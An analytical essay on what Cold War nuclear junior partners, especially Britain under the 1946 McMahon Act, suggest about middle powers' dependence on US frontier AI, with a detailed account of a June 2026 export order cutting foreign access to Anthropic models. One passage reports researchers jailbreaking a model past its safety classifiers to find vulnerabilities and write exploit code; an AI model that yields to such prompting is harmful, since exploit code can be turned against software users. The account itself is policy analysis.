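# Nuclear precedents for middle-power influence and where they fail for frontier AI

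## Nuclear junior partners, frontier AI and how to test a comparison

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons. Weaker states such as Britain, Canada, Belgium, West Germany and Ireland still gained some say over who else got the bomb, where the superpowers kept theirs and when they might use them, though their methods and success varied. Governments outside the United States and China now face a similar problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a few firms in those two countries build the models and everyone else depends on those firms for access. The nuclear record is an obvious source of advice, but people disagree about how much of it applies, because private companies own frontier models and because software, unlike plutonium, costs almost nothing to copy.

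### Middle powers and junior partners

A middle power is a state with real wealth, skills or diplomatic weight that does not lead in the technology in question. For AI, that means any such state other than the United States and China. Scholars have not agreed on a definition. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* reserves the term for most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, think wealth is the wrong criterion, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in their sample. They instead define a middle power by its position, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making affects how others deploy frontier models. Chatham House, a London think tank, adds intention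 as a criterion and counts countries that cannot compete in the AI race but intend to influence it.

France and Canada are borderline cases under any such definition. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models. But according to the estimates that Schwab and colleagues use, neither company has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California law.

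A junior partner is a middle power that works with a leading power on a technology and depends on it for access. The nuclear junior partners sought influence in six ways:

- Britain pooled its atomic research with the American wartime project in return for assurances that the collaboration would continue.
- Britain then built a bomb of its own, which it first tested in 1952, partly so that Washington would take it seriously again.
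- Belgium, which ruled the Congo, and Canada sold the Americans uranium when ore was scarce.
- Britain, whose soil hosted American bombers, sought a right of consent before those aircraft carried out a nuclear attack.
- West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and gained a place in NATO and later in the alliance's nuclear planning.
- Ireland, which had no nuclear programme to bargain with, began a campaign at the United Nations in 1958 that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

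### Why fissile material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Weapon makers use highly enriched uranium and plutonium, known as fissile materials. A shortage of these materials is the main constraint on building a bomb, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009).

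Mined uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and 99.3 percent uranium-238. These two forms of uranium have almost the same chemical and physical properties, so separating them is slow and expensive. An ordinary power reactor runs on uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235. Weapon designers usually want 90 percent or more, although anything above 20 percent counts as highly enriched and would work in a bomb in large enough amounts.

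Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor produces it by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. This chemical separation is easier than enriching uranium because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But the spent fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) calculates that some 80 percent of this went on plants for producing fissile material and 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. K-25, an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos. Physicists in many countries already understood chain reactions. Germany's were not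 far behind in theory, in Wellerstein's view, but their country never came close to an industrial programme. The 80 percent probably overstates what a later entrant had to spend, since the Americans pursued three enrichment methods at once (National Park Service, *What is the Manhattan Project?*), but any country would still have found producing the material harder than designing the bomb.

Fissile material is scarce and physical, so a junior partner with an ore deposit could withhold the ore, and one that had made its own plutonium kept it whatever Washington decided afterwards. Inspectors can also measure fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

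### How a frontier model reaches its users

Training a frontier model requires specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. In the first stage, a developer runs a very large body of text, images and other data through a neural network, a program made of many connected nodes. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers to which more than 100 independent experts contributed. In the second stage, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

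All this produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

The leading American firms mostly keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, running the models in data centres they control. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but its users still need hardware. They increasingly need a lot of it, because newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before answering, which takes more compute per use.

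Neither arrangement looks much like the uranium trade. A customer who pays for online access owns nothing that keeps working once the supplier cuts off access. However, AI capability can leak in a way that uranium cannot, through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it spreads capability even when the stronger model's weights stay secret.

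As of December 2026, American firms lead in frontier AI, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, lags by 93 days. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90 percent of the compute that developers use to build and run frontier systems.

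Middle powers build AI models too. South Korea produced eight of the models that the research group Epoch AI counted as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The gap in spending is larger. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected 2026 capital spending of five American companies at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI. The European Union's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI computing centres offered at most €10 billion in public funds.

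### The case against the nuclear analogy

Some critics think we shouldn't reason about AI from nuclear history at all. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, AI lacks what they call an excludable input, which is something that a few suppliers control and everyone else needs. Third, a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

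The claim about excludable inputs is the most open to challenge. Advanced chips come closest to being excludable, and Horowitz and Kahn grant that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production. They reply that smugglers have carried restricted chips into China and that competitors may in time catch up. That is a good argument against trying to stop the spread of AI permanently, but a weaker one against a bargain, which only requires that the other side cannot do without the input while the bargain lasts. Online access has also turned out to be quite excludable. A year after Horowitz and Kahn wrote, the US ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company suspended both models for everyone because, as Brookings notes, it could not verify nationality in real time.

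Their point about degrees of value matters more for middle powers. Testing a bomb marked a clear threshold that other states could detect. British and American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters, but an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that the first deployment of a superintelligent AI is unlikely to leave comparable evidence. A 2024 chart from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists advantages that do not plateau among the traits that set AI apart. If that is right, a government that pays for an excellent model this year will have to pay again next year to keep its position. Because value comes in degrees, a second-best model is still worth having, which is some comfort to states without a frontier model.

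Hatz (2025) reaches a more favorable verdict in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. To qualify, a work had to focus mainly on AI risk or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. These criteria bias the sample towards authors who find the comparison useful, because those who think it worthless seldom work through a nuclear case to derive advice from it.

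Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, including the first attempts to control it;
- international security, where some authors adapt the theory of deterrence to a race for superintelligence;
- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model and also the favourite target;
- domestic safety regulation, which borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations.

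The review does not cover how a weaker ally gets something from a stronger one. The closest it comes is a warning that controls run by a "club" of advanced states could deepen the divide between members and outsiders.

The differences that critics stress recur across this literature. AI is general-purpose software that is hard to detect and monitor, and it develops fast and unpredictably. Private companies lead the work, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology early on. Nothing has yet produced agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the agreement about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima. Even authors who favour controlling chips as uranium is controlled concede that chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

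Hatz's central finding is that the comparison remains useful despite all this, because much of its value never depended on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and provides warnings. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous atomic activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is among the 43, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to see any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead the same way. That warning applies even if AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful, because it shows what the policy relied on. Some of the reviewed authors also caution that there has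 been only one nuclear age, which nobody can rerun with a different policy.

### Four questions for each precedent

A general verdict on the analogy is not much help to a government that wants to know whether, for instance, the Netherlands can do with chip-making machines what Belgium did with uranium. For that one has to take each precedent apart. Most of the nuclear cases were exchanges of some kind, and four questions bring out what an exchange rested on:

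1. What did the junior partner supply?
2. Why did the leading power want it?
3. Who could grant the favour in return?
4. What made the grant last?

The next step is to check whether each of those conditions holds for frontier AI. If one doesn't, the precedent may still be useful for identifying what a middle power would have to secure by other means.

To tell whether a country had leverage or only an asset, we need to know why the leading power wanted what it received. Uranium gave its owner influence only while the buyer had too few other sources. A middle power today may have good researchers, factory data or cheap electricity and still lack leverage if American firms can hire, buy or build elsewhere.

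The US government owned American nuclear weapons and controlled the information about them, so allies went to the government for help, though the president and Congress might disagree. A frontier AI model belongs to a company, but the government can forbid the company to sell access, so a foreign customer needs the consent of both.

A grant may last because a law or treaty backs it, because the leading power still needs what it receives in return, or because the junior partner already holds what was granted, as with plutonium or downloaded weights. Britain's wartime assurance of continued atomic collaboration was a private understanding between Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, and it did not survive the McMahon Act, which Congress passed in 1946.

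## How the United States cut Britain off in 1946

Between 1943 and 1945, Roosevelt and then Truman signed three documents on atomic cooperation with Britain. Congress approved none of them, and most of its members did not know the documents existed. American officials stopped supplying information to Britain when the war ended. In August 1946, the McMahon Act, formally the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, made withholding it a legal requirement.

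### Three promises

Britain had the lead at first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists in Birmingham, showed that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a very powerful explosive. The following year, a committee of British scientists set out how to build a bomb. According to the historian Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British, who thought their science was ahead, showed no enthusiasm. A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that the early British research was "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists into the project at all.

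Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff by signing the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. The two countries would pool their scientists and build the large plants in the United States. Neither would use the bomb against the other, and each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would run the collaboration.

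Under the terms on information, scientists in the same field of research would exchange everything. But for the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve ad hoc arrangements only where these helped to finish the bomb as soon as possible. Churchill also disclaimed any post-war industrial or commercial benefit beyond what the president considered fair. Britain therefore had a weak claim to knowledge about the plants, which were the most expensive part of the project, and no clear claim to anything after the war.

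The second promise did cover peacetime. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders initialled an aide-mémoire, a short written record of their conversation. It provided for "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was the best assurance Britain ever got, but Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government. Truman knew nothing of it when he took office in April 1945, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history. American officials had no authenticated text, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. In his covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill explained that an Air Ministry unit had photographed the document and a trusted officer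 had flown the picture out.

The third promise came in November 1945, when Truman met Clement Attlee, who had succeeded Churchill, and Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, in Washington. On 15 November the three publicly called for a United Nations commission to control atomic energy. The next day they signed a short private memorandum stating their desire for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" between their countries. They left the Combined Policy Committee to work out what that meant.

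### The talks fail before the law passes

Britain wanted help with its planned nuclear plants. In October 1945 its ambassador had told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain would set up a research establishment with a reactor and was considering large-scale production of fissile material. In December the committee began drafting a replacement for the Quebec Agreement. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that members wanted an executive agreement, which a president can make without Senate approval.

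*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later account by the State Department official Gordon Arneson, describes how the talks broke down. The American members first pointed to Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires states to register new treaties. A public atomic pact between three allies might wreck the negotiations on international control. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans asked whether they should help to put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms of cooperation in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the Quebec terms and so need registering. The talks collapsed on 15 April.

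Attlee appealed to Truman the next day. He argued that "full and effective cooperation" had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of material. He added that knowledge of plants had accumulated in America only because the allies had agreed to build them there. Truman replied on 20 April that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build another atomic plant. "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum," he wrote, in a letter he quotes in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a 1956 newspaper instalment of his memoirs. According to Arneson's summary, the American position was that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic scientific information.

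Attlee's answer of 7 June was longer and angrier. He wrote that Britain had assisted the American project from 1941 "in the confident belief" that the resulting knowledge would be freely available, and had concentrated its own effort on radar and jet engines. When the war ended, the Americans had told the British that the sharing of information must stop until the governments made new arrangements. Yet cooperation continued on raw materials, where the United States gained from it. Attlee claimed that Britain was entitled to full information "both by the documents and by the history of our common efforts". Truman did not reply immediately. He explained in his memoirs that he could not state a policy to Britain until Congress had acted.

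Canada did not join the protest. Attlee had urged King to take a strong position on the disputed phrase, but King declined. In its letter, the Canadian embassy said only that Canada had given the United States full information about its own work, and that an American official was permanently stationed at Chalk River, the Canadian reactor site. Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, told Truman that the letter was a way of avoiding any interpretation (*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, 1946).

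### How the bill hardened

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut had introduced his bill on 20 December 1945. It dealt mainly with control of the atomic programme at home, which it moved from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, opposed the bill partly because he thought its security provisions were weak, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Section 10 of the bill was titled "Dissemination of Information", and the bill originally offered some prospect of scientific exchange with other countries. In a letter to McMahon on 2 February, Truman (1946) asked that the new commission be able to carry out international agreements at once, including agreements on information.

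Later that month the public learned that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy network, which Truman, Attlee and King had known about when they met in November. Police investigations led to the imprisonment of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory. The news helped those in Washington who believed in guarding an atomic secret. It also embarrassed the scientists who had been campaigning for openness, because May's defence closely resembled their own arguments. Section 10 of the bill became "Control of Information". The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and Truman signed it on 1 August.

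### What the Act forbade

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material within American jurisdiction and every plant capable of making enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The commission could lend material to researchers and hospitals, but section 5 barred it from supplying any foreign government. The same section made it illegal to export fissile material or to take part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad, so an American engineer could not legally help the British build a plutonium plant.

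Section 10 controlled knowledge through a legal category called Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. Lay's *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* of December 1953 explained that data fell into the category whether the commission, another agency or a private person produced it. The definition made no exception for work to which British scientists had contributed.

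Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to give an advantage to "any foreign nation" faced up to 20 years in prison, and that phrase covered allies such as Britain as well as enemies. Someone who merely had reason to believe that a foreign nation would gain from the disclosure faced up to ten. The death penalty applied only to people who intended to injure the United States, and only if the jury recommended it. The commission could not reclassify Restricted Data as ordinary military secrets, which the government did share with allies. It could only declassify information that was safe to publish.

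The Act left some room for interpretation. Section 10 expressly banned only exchanges of information on industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. For other information, the commission had to "assure the common defense and security", and officials later decided that a limited exchange with Britain could meet that test. So although the Act made sharing difficult and risky, the cutoff was partly the executive's choice.

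The wartime promises could not override the Act. Under section 8, an international arrangement took precedence over the Act only if the United States made it after the Act became law and it was either a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress". The three British documents met neither condition. Roosevelt could share atomic secrets in wartime on his own authority, but he could not bind a later Congress by a private understanding. The bargain's secrecy made things worse, because legislators could not defend or even consider a commitment they had never heard of.

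Attlee also appealed to Britain's past contribution, but that argument had no legal force either. Under the Act, people could claim compensation for fissile material or patents the government took, but there was nothing comparable for an ally that had supplied ideas and scientists. Britain had already handed over what the Americans wanted, and withdrawing its scientists in 1946 would not have slowed a bomb that was already finished. The Americans continued to cooperate over uranium, which they still needed.

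### What Britain lost and what it kept

Britain lost access to plant designs, American experience of building and running those plants, and new weapons data, but it kept what its scientists had learned. Several of them had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who went on to lead the design of Britain's bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, who became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the new British research centre. Others brought back reactor experience from the Montreal laboratory. In July 1949 the *New York Times* described Britain as having nearly all the scientific and technical background needed to make the bomb, in a dispatch that a New Zealand newspaper carried as *Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

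The cutoff hurt Britain most in producing fissile material, the expensive part of the Manhattan Project. Britain had the physics and a stock of uranium ore, but had to work out much of the engineering itself. Bomb design was the cheap part, and British scientists had come home with a good knowledge of it. American law could not take that knowledge away from Penney and his colleagues, and the British programme that started from it tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952.

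### Repairs that mostly failed

In June 1947 Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, complained to the American ambassador that the United States had not kept to the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. The ambassador replied that his government was bound by the legislation, as he reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*.

In January 1948 an informal agreement, the modus vivendi, replaced the Quebec Agreement. It got the Americans more uranium and opened nine areas to technical exchange, including health and safety, isotopes and low-power reactors. But agreeing on an area did not, in the Americans' view, commit them to share anything in particular within it. They also excluded information directly and primarily related to weapons or to plants for weapons materials, and even the basic metallurgy of plutonium. According to Lay's report, only six of the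 nine areas were active by the end of 1953. The two sides had spent most of five years discussing whether to open another, on the properties of the elements.

A better deal seemed possible in 1949, when Britain asked for the information it needed to produce bombs and a majority of the Atomic Energy Commission reportedly recommended agreeing. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that year, and Britain pressed for complete collaboration. But the Americans had already received the uranium they wanted from the modus vivendi. In early 1950, Fuchs confessed to passing secrets from his time at Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Acheson, by then secretary of state, recalled that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

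Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked with May in Canada and with Fuchs at Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Donald Maclean, who defected in 1951, had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington and had told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain would build atomic weapons. The spy cases did lasting damage. In December 1953 the National Security Council still assumed that much of any atomic information given to allies would leak to Moscow. But the cases don't explain the original cutoff. American officials had stopped sharing information months before the public heard of the Canadian spy network, and Brown thinks a joint programme was already unlikely when Fuchs was exposed.

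Congress first loosened the Act in October 1951, for Canada's sake as much as Britain's. American officials needed to exchange information with the Canadians on processing uranium into reactor feed, and doubted that the law let them. Under *Public Law 235* (1951), the commission could share certain data on reactors and on producing fissile material, but not on weapon design. All its members had to agree that the exchange would substantially promote American security. The president had to approve in writing after advice from the National Security Council, and the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then had 30 days to consider it. Two years later, the commission had used this procedure twice, once for Canada and once for Britain.

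The 1954 revision had a different purpose. Eisenhower's advisers wanted allies to plan sensibly for a nuclear war and to stand by the United States in a crisis, which would leave Washington freer to use its weapons. They favoured telling allies more about the effects and battlefield uses of atomic weapons, but not how to make them. Congress amended the law accordingly, but Brown finds few practical benefits for Britain, which had to wait until 1958 for a durable agreement.

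### Would Congress have exempted Britain had it known?

Some evidence supports the charitable reading that Congress acted in ignorance in 1946. Churchill told the House of Commons that he had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in January 1952, more than five years after the Act passed (Hansard (1954)). Legislators who knew the history were willing to protect some cooperation. When the Joint Committee amended the law in 1951, it deliberately left the existing exchange with Britain and Canada alone, on the ground that the exchange had "its roots in the War-time partnership".

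But Congress did have some information about the partnership. Truman had said publicly in 1945 that the three countries were in "equal partnership", as a member of Parliament later reminded the Commons (Hansard (1951)). In November 1945 the press reported a British MP's allegation that a secret Quebec agreement gave the Americans a virtual monopoly of industrial development (Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). That allegation would have given Congress little reason to think it owed Britain anything.

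In 1947 the Joint Committee learned that the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and that Britain was receiving half of the uranium shipped from the Congo. The administration consulted the committee fully, then set out to end the wartime agreements and obtain Britain's spare ore. Relations with Moscow had worsened by then, so the episode is an imperfect guide to how Congress would have reacted in 1946.

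More importantly, an exemption would have allowed Truman to share information, not required him to, and he had already refused to provide plant designs in April 1946, before either house had passed the bill. With full disclosure, Britain might have kept a wider exchange on basic research, but it would probably still have had to design its own plutonium plants.

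## The June 2026 order and what a cut-off AI customer keeps

Almost eighty years after the McMahon Act, the United States again cut its allies off from an American technology, this time for 18 days. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

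### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to repair weaknesses in their own systems. On 2 June Anthropic widened the programme, with plans to add 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Union also received an offer in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the White House issued an executive order, also on 2 June, inviting developers to show the government their most powerful models before anyone else.

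Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. They share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

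Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). In the letter itself, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

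Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing special. In its own tests, less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. The company argued that new releases would stop across the industry if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its point about Kimi is hard to dismiss because anyone in Beijing or Moscow could already use that model.

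On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. All were American organisations, mostly operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees regained access too, but foreign organisations remained cut off. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing members had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still "coordinating" their access with the government.

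### A licence requirement by letter

American export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually does this by publishing a rule. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic. The letter imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.

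The letter rested on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never before used these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

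Lawyers also dispute whether Anthropic had exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that a customer types a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over such use, which suggests that some in Congress think it has none now. In the government's favour, access makes distillation possible, and the legal site Lawfare found the order's legal framework at least "facially plausible". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

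The order was legally doubtful because the models had never left Anthropic's control, but that control also made the order effective, since the company could withdraw the models everywhere in an evening.

### Britain's reported request

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. The New York Post, in *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), quoted an administration official who called an exemption for any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical". The British government later denied asking for one. The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know exactly what it requested. No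 ally received an exemption.

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* offers a possible reason. Officials reportedly wanted mainly to have Anthropic withdraw the models altogether while they assessed the danger, and an exemption for Britain would have defeated that purpose. They reportedly did not want to single out Britain or Europe, and indicated that any relaxation would probably be global, which is roughly what happened with Fable 5.

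The order cast doubt on a forecast published only days earlier. In *Europe 2031*, a group of European researchers and investors predicted that the United States would sort its allies into tiers for access to AI. Britain would be in the top tier because it belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most other European countries would be in the second. But Key, in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, concluded that the order left no exception for "best friends". Canada was not exempt either. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify.

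*Europe 2031* describes a time when demand for AI exceeds the available compute, so one emergency doesn't refute it. Leaders at the G7 summit in Évian that month discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could yet produce tiers of the kind it describes. But Five Eyes membership gives no automatic right to American models. If Britain wants priority, it will have to negotiate for it, and the wartime atomic agreements show why it should check who is bound by the result.

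### 1946 and 2026 compared

| | Britain, 1946 | Foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | A letter to one company under existing export-control law |
| Notice given | Seven months of public debate on the bill, though officials had already stopped sharing | About 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for customers |
| What was cut | Information on weapons and on producing fissile material | Use of two models; Anthropic's other models stayed available |
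| Duration | Twelve years until a durable agreement, with limited exchanges from 1948 | 18 days; longer for foreign Glasswing members awaiting Mythos 5 |
| Who could reverse it | Congress, though officials had some discretion | The commerce secretary, or a court |
| What the excluded party kept | Its scientists' knowledge and a stock of uranium ore | Past outputs and experience of using the models, but no working copy |

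Britain lost American nuclear cooperation in 1946 but kept the knowledge of William Penney and his colleagues. A customer who had used Fable 5 for three days before being cut off could neither run the model nor build another.

Customers kept what the models had already produced. A company that had used Mythos 5 to find a flaw in its software could still fix it, and a programmer could go on using code that Fable 5 had written. But they could no longer use the models to find other flaws or revise the code. Companies whose products automatically sent requests to Fable 5 had to disable or reroute those connections, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

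The immediate damage was small because people had not had time to depend on the new models and could go back to an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.8. They lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model available. If the US government had instead cut off every American model, many foreign customers would have had to rely on open-weight models, a much bigger loss for anyone who needs frontier capabilities.

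The closest counterparts to Penney today are foreigners who work inside American AI companies and learn how to train a frontier model. The June order also covered them, until the exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff. An engineer who goes home can take a lot of knowledge but would still need an enormous amount of compute to use it, much as Penney needed plutonium.

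### Why it lasted only 18 days

The 1946 cutoff did the United States very little harm, and no American company lost a sale. In June 2026, Anthropic lost the use of its flagship product days after filing to go public. American customers also lost access. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the curbs took the strongest tools away from cyber defenders while China advanced, according to DW. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that company and government negotiators talked daily.

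This pressure probably helped end the order, but it may not have been the main reason. On the first day, an official told Axios that the restriction needed to last until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models, along with staff and compute for joint research.

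Even then, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane found no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice or appeal. Foreign customers had no part in the settlement and got no protection from it.

Another order might also be easier to sustain. The June order hurt Americans because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. While it was in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If the company can reliably check nationality in the future, it could comply with another order by cutting off only foreigners, and American users would have much less reason to complain.

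### Is a new Restricted Data forming?

American AI policy so far has nothing like Restricted Data, the McMahon Act's category of atomic secrets, but some recent measures point in that direction.

Under the executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials identify covered models using a classified test of cyber capabilities. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The think tank suggests thinking of covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced, but this is a general description. The official threshold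 remains secret, whereas in 1946 foreign governments could read the definition of what they were not allowed to have.

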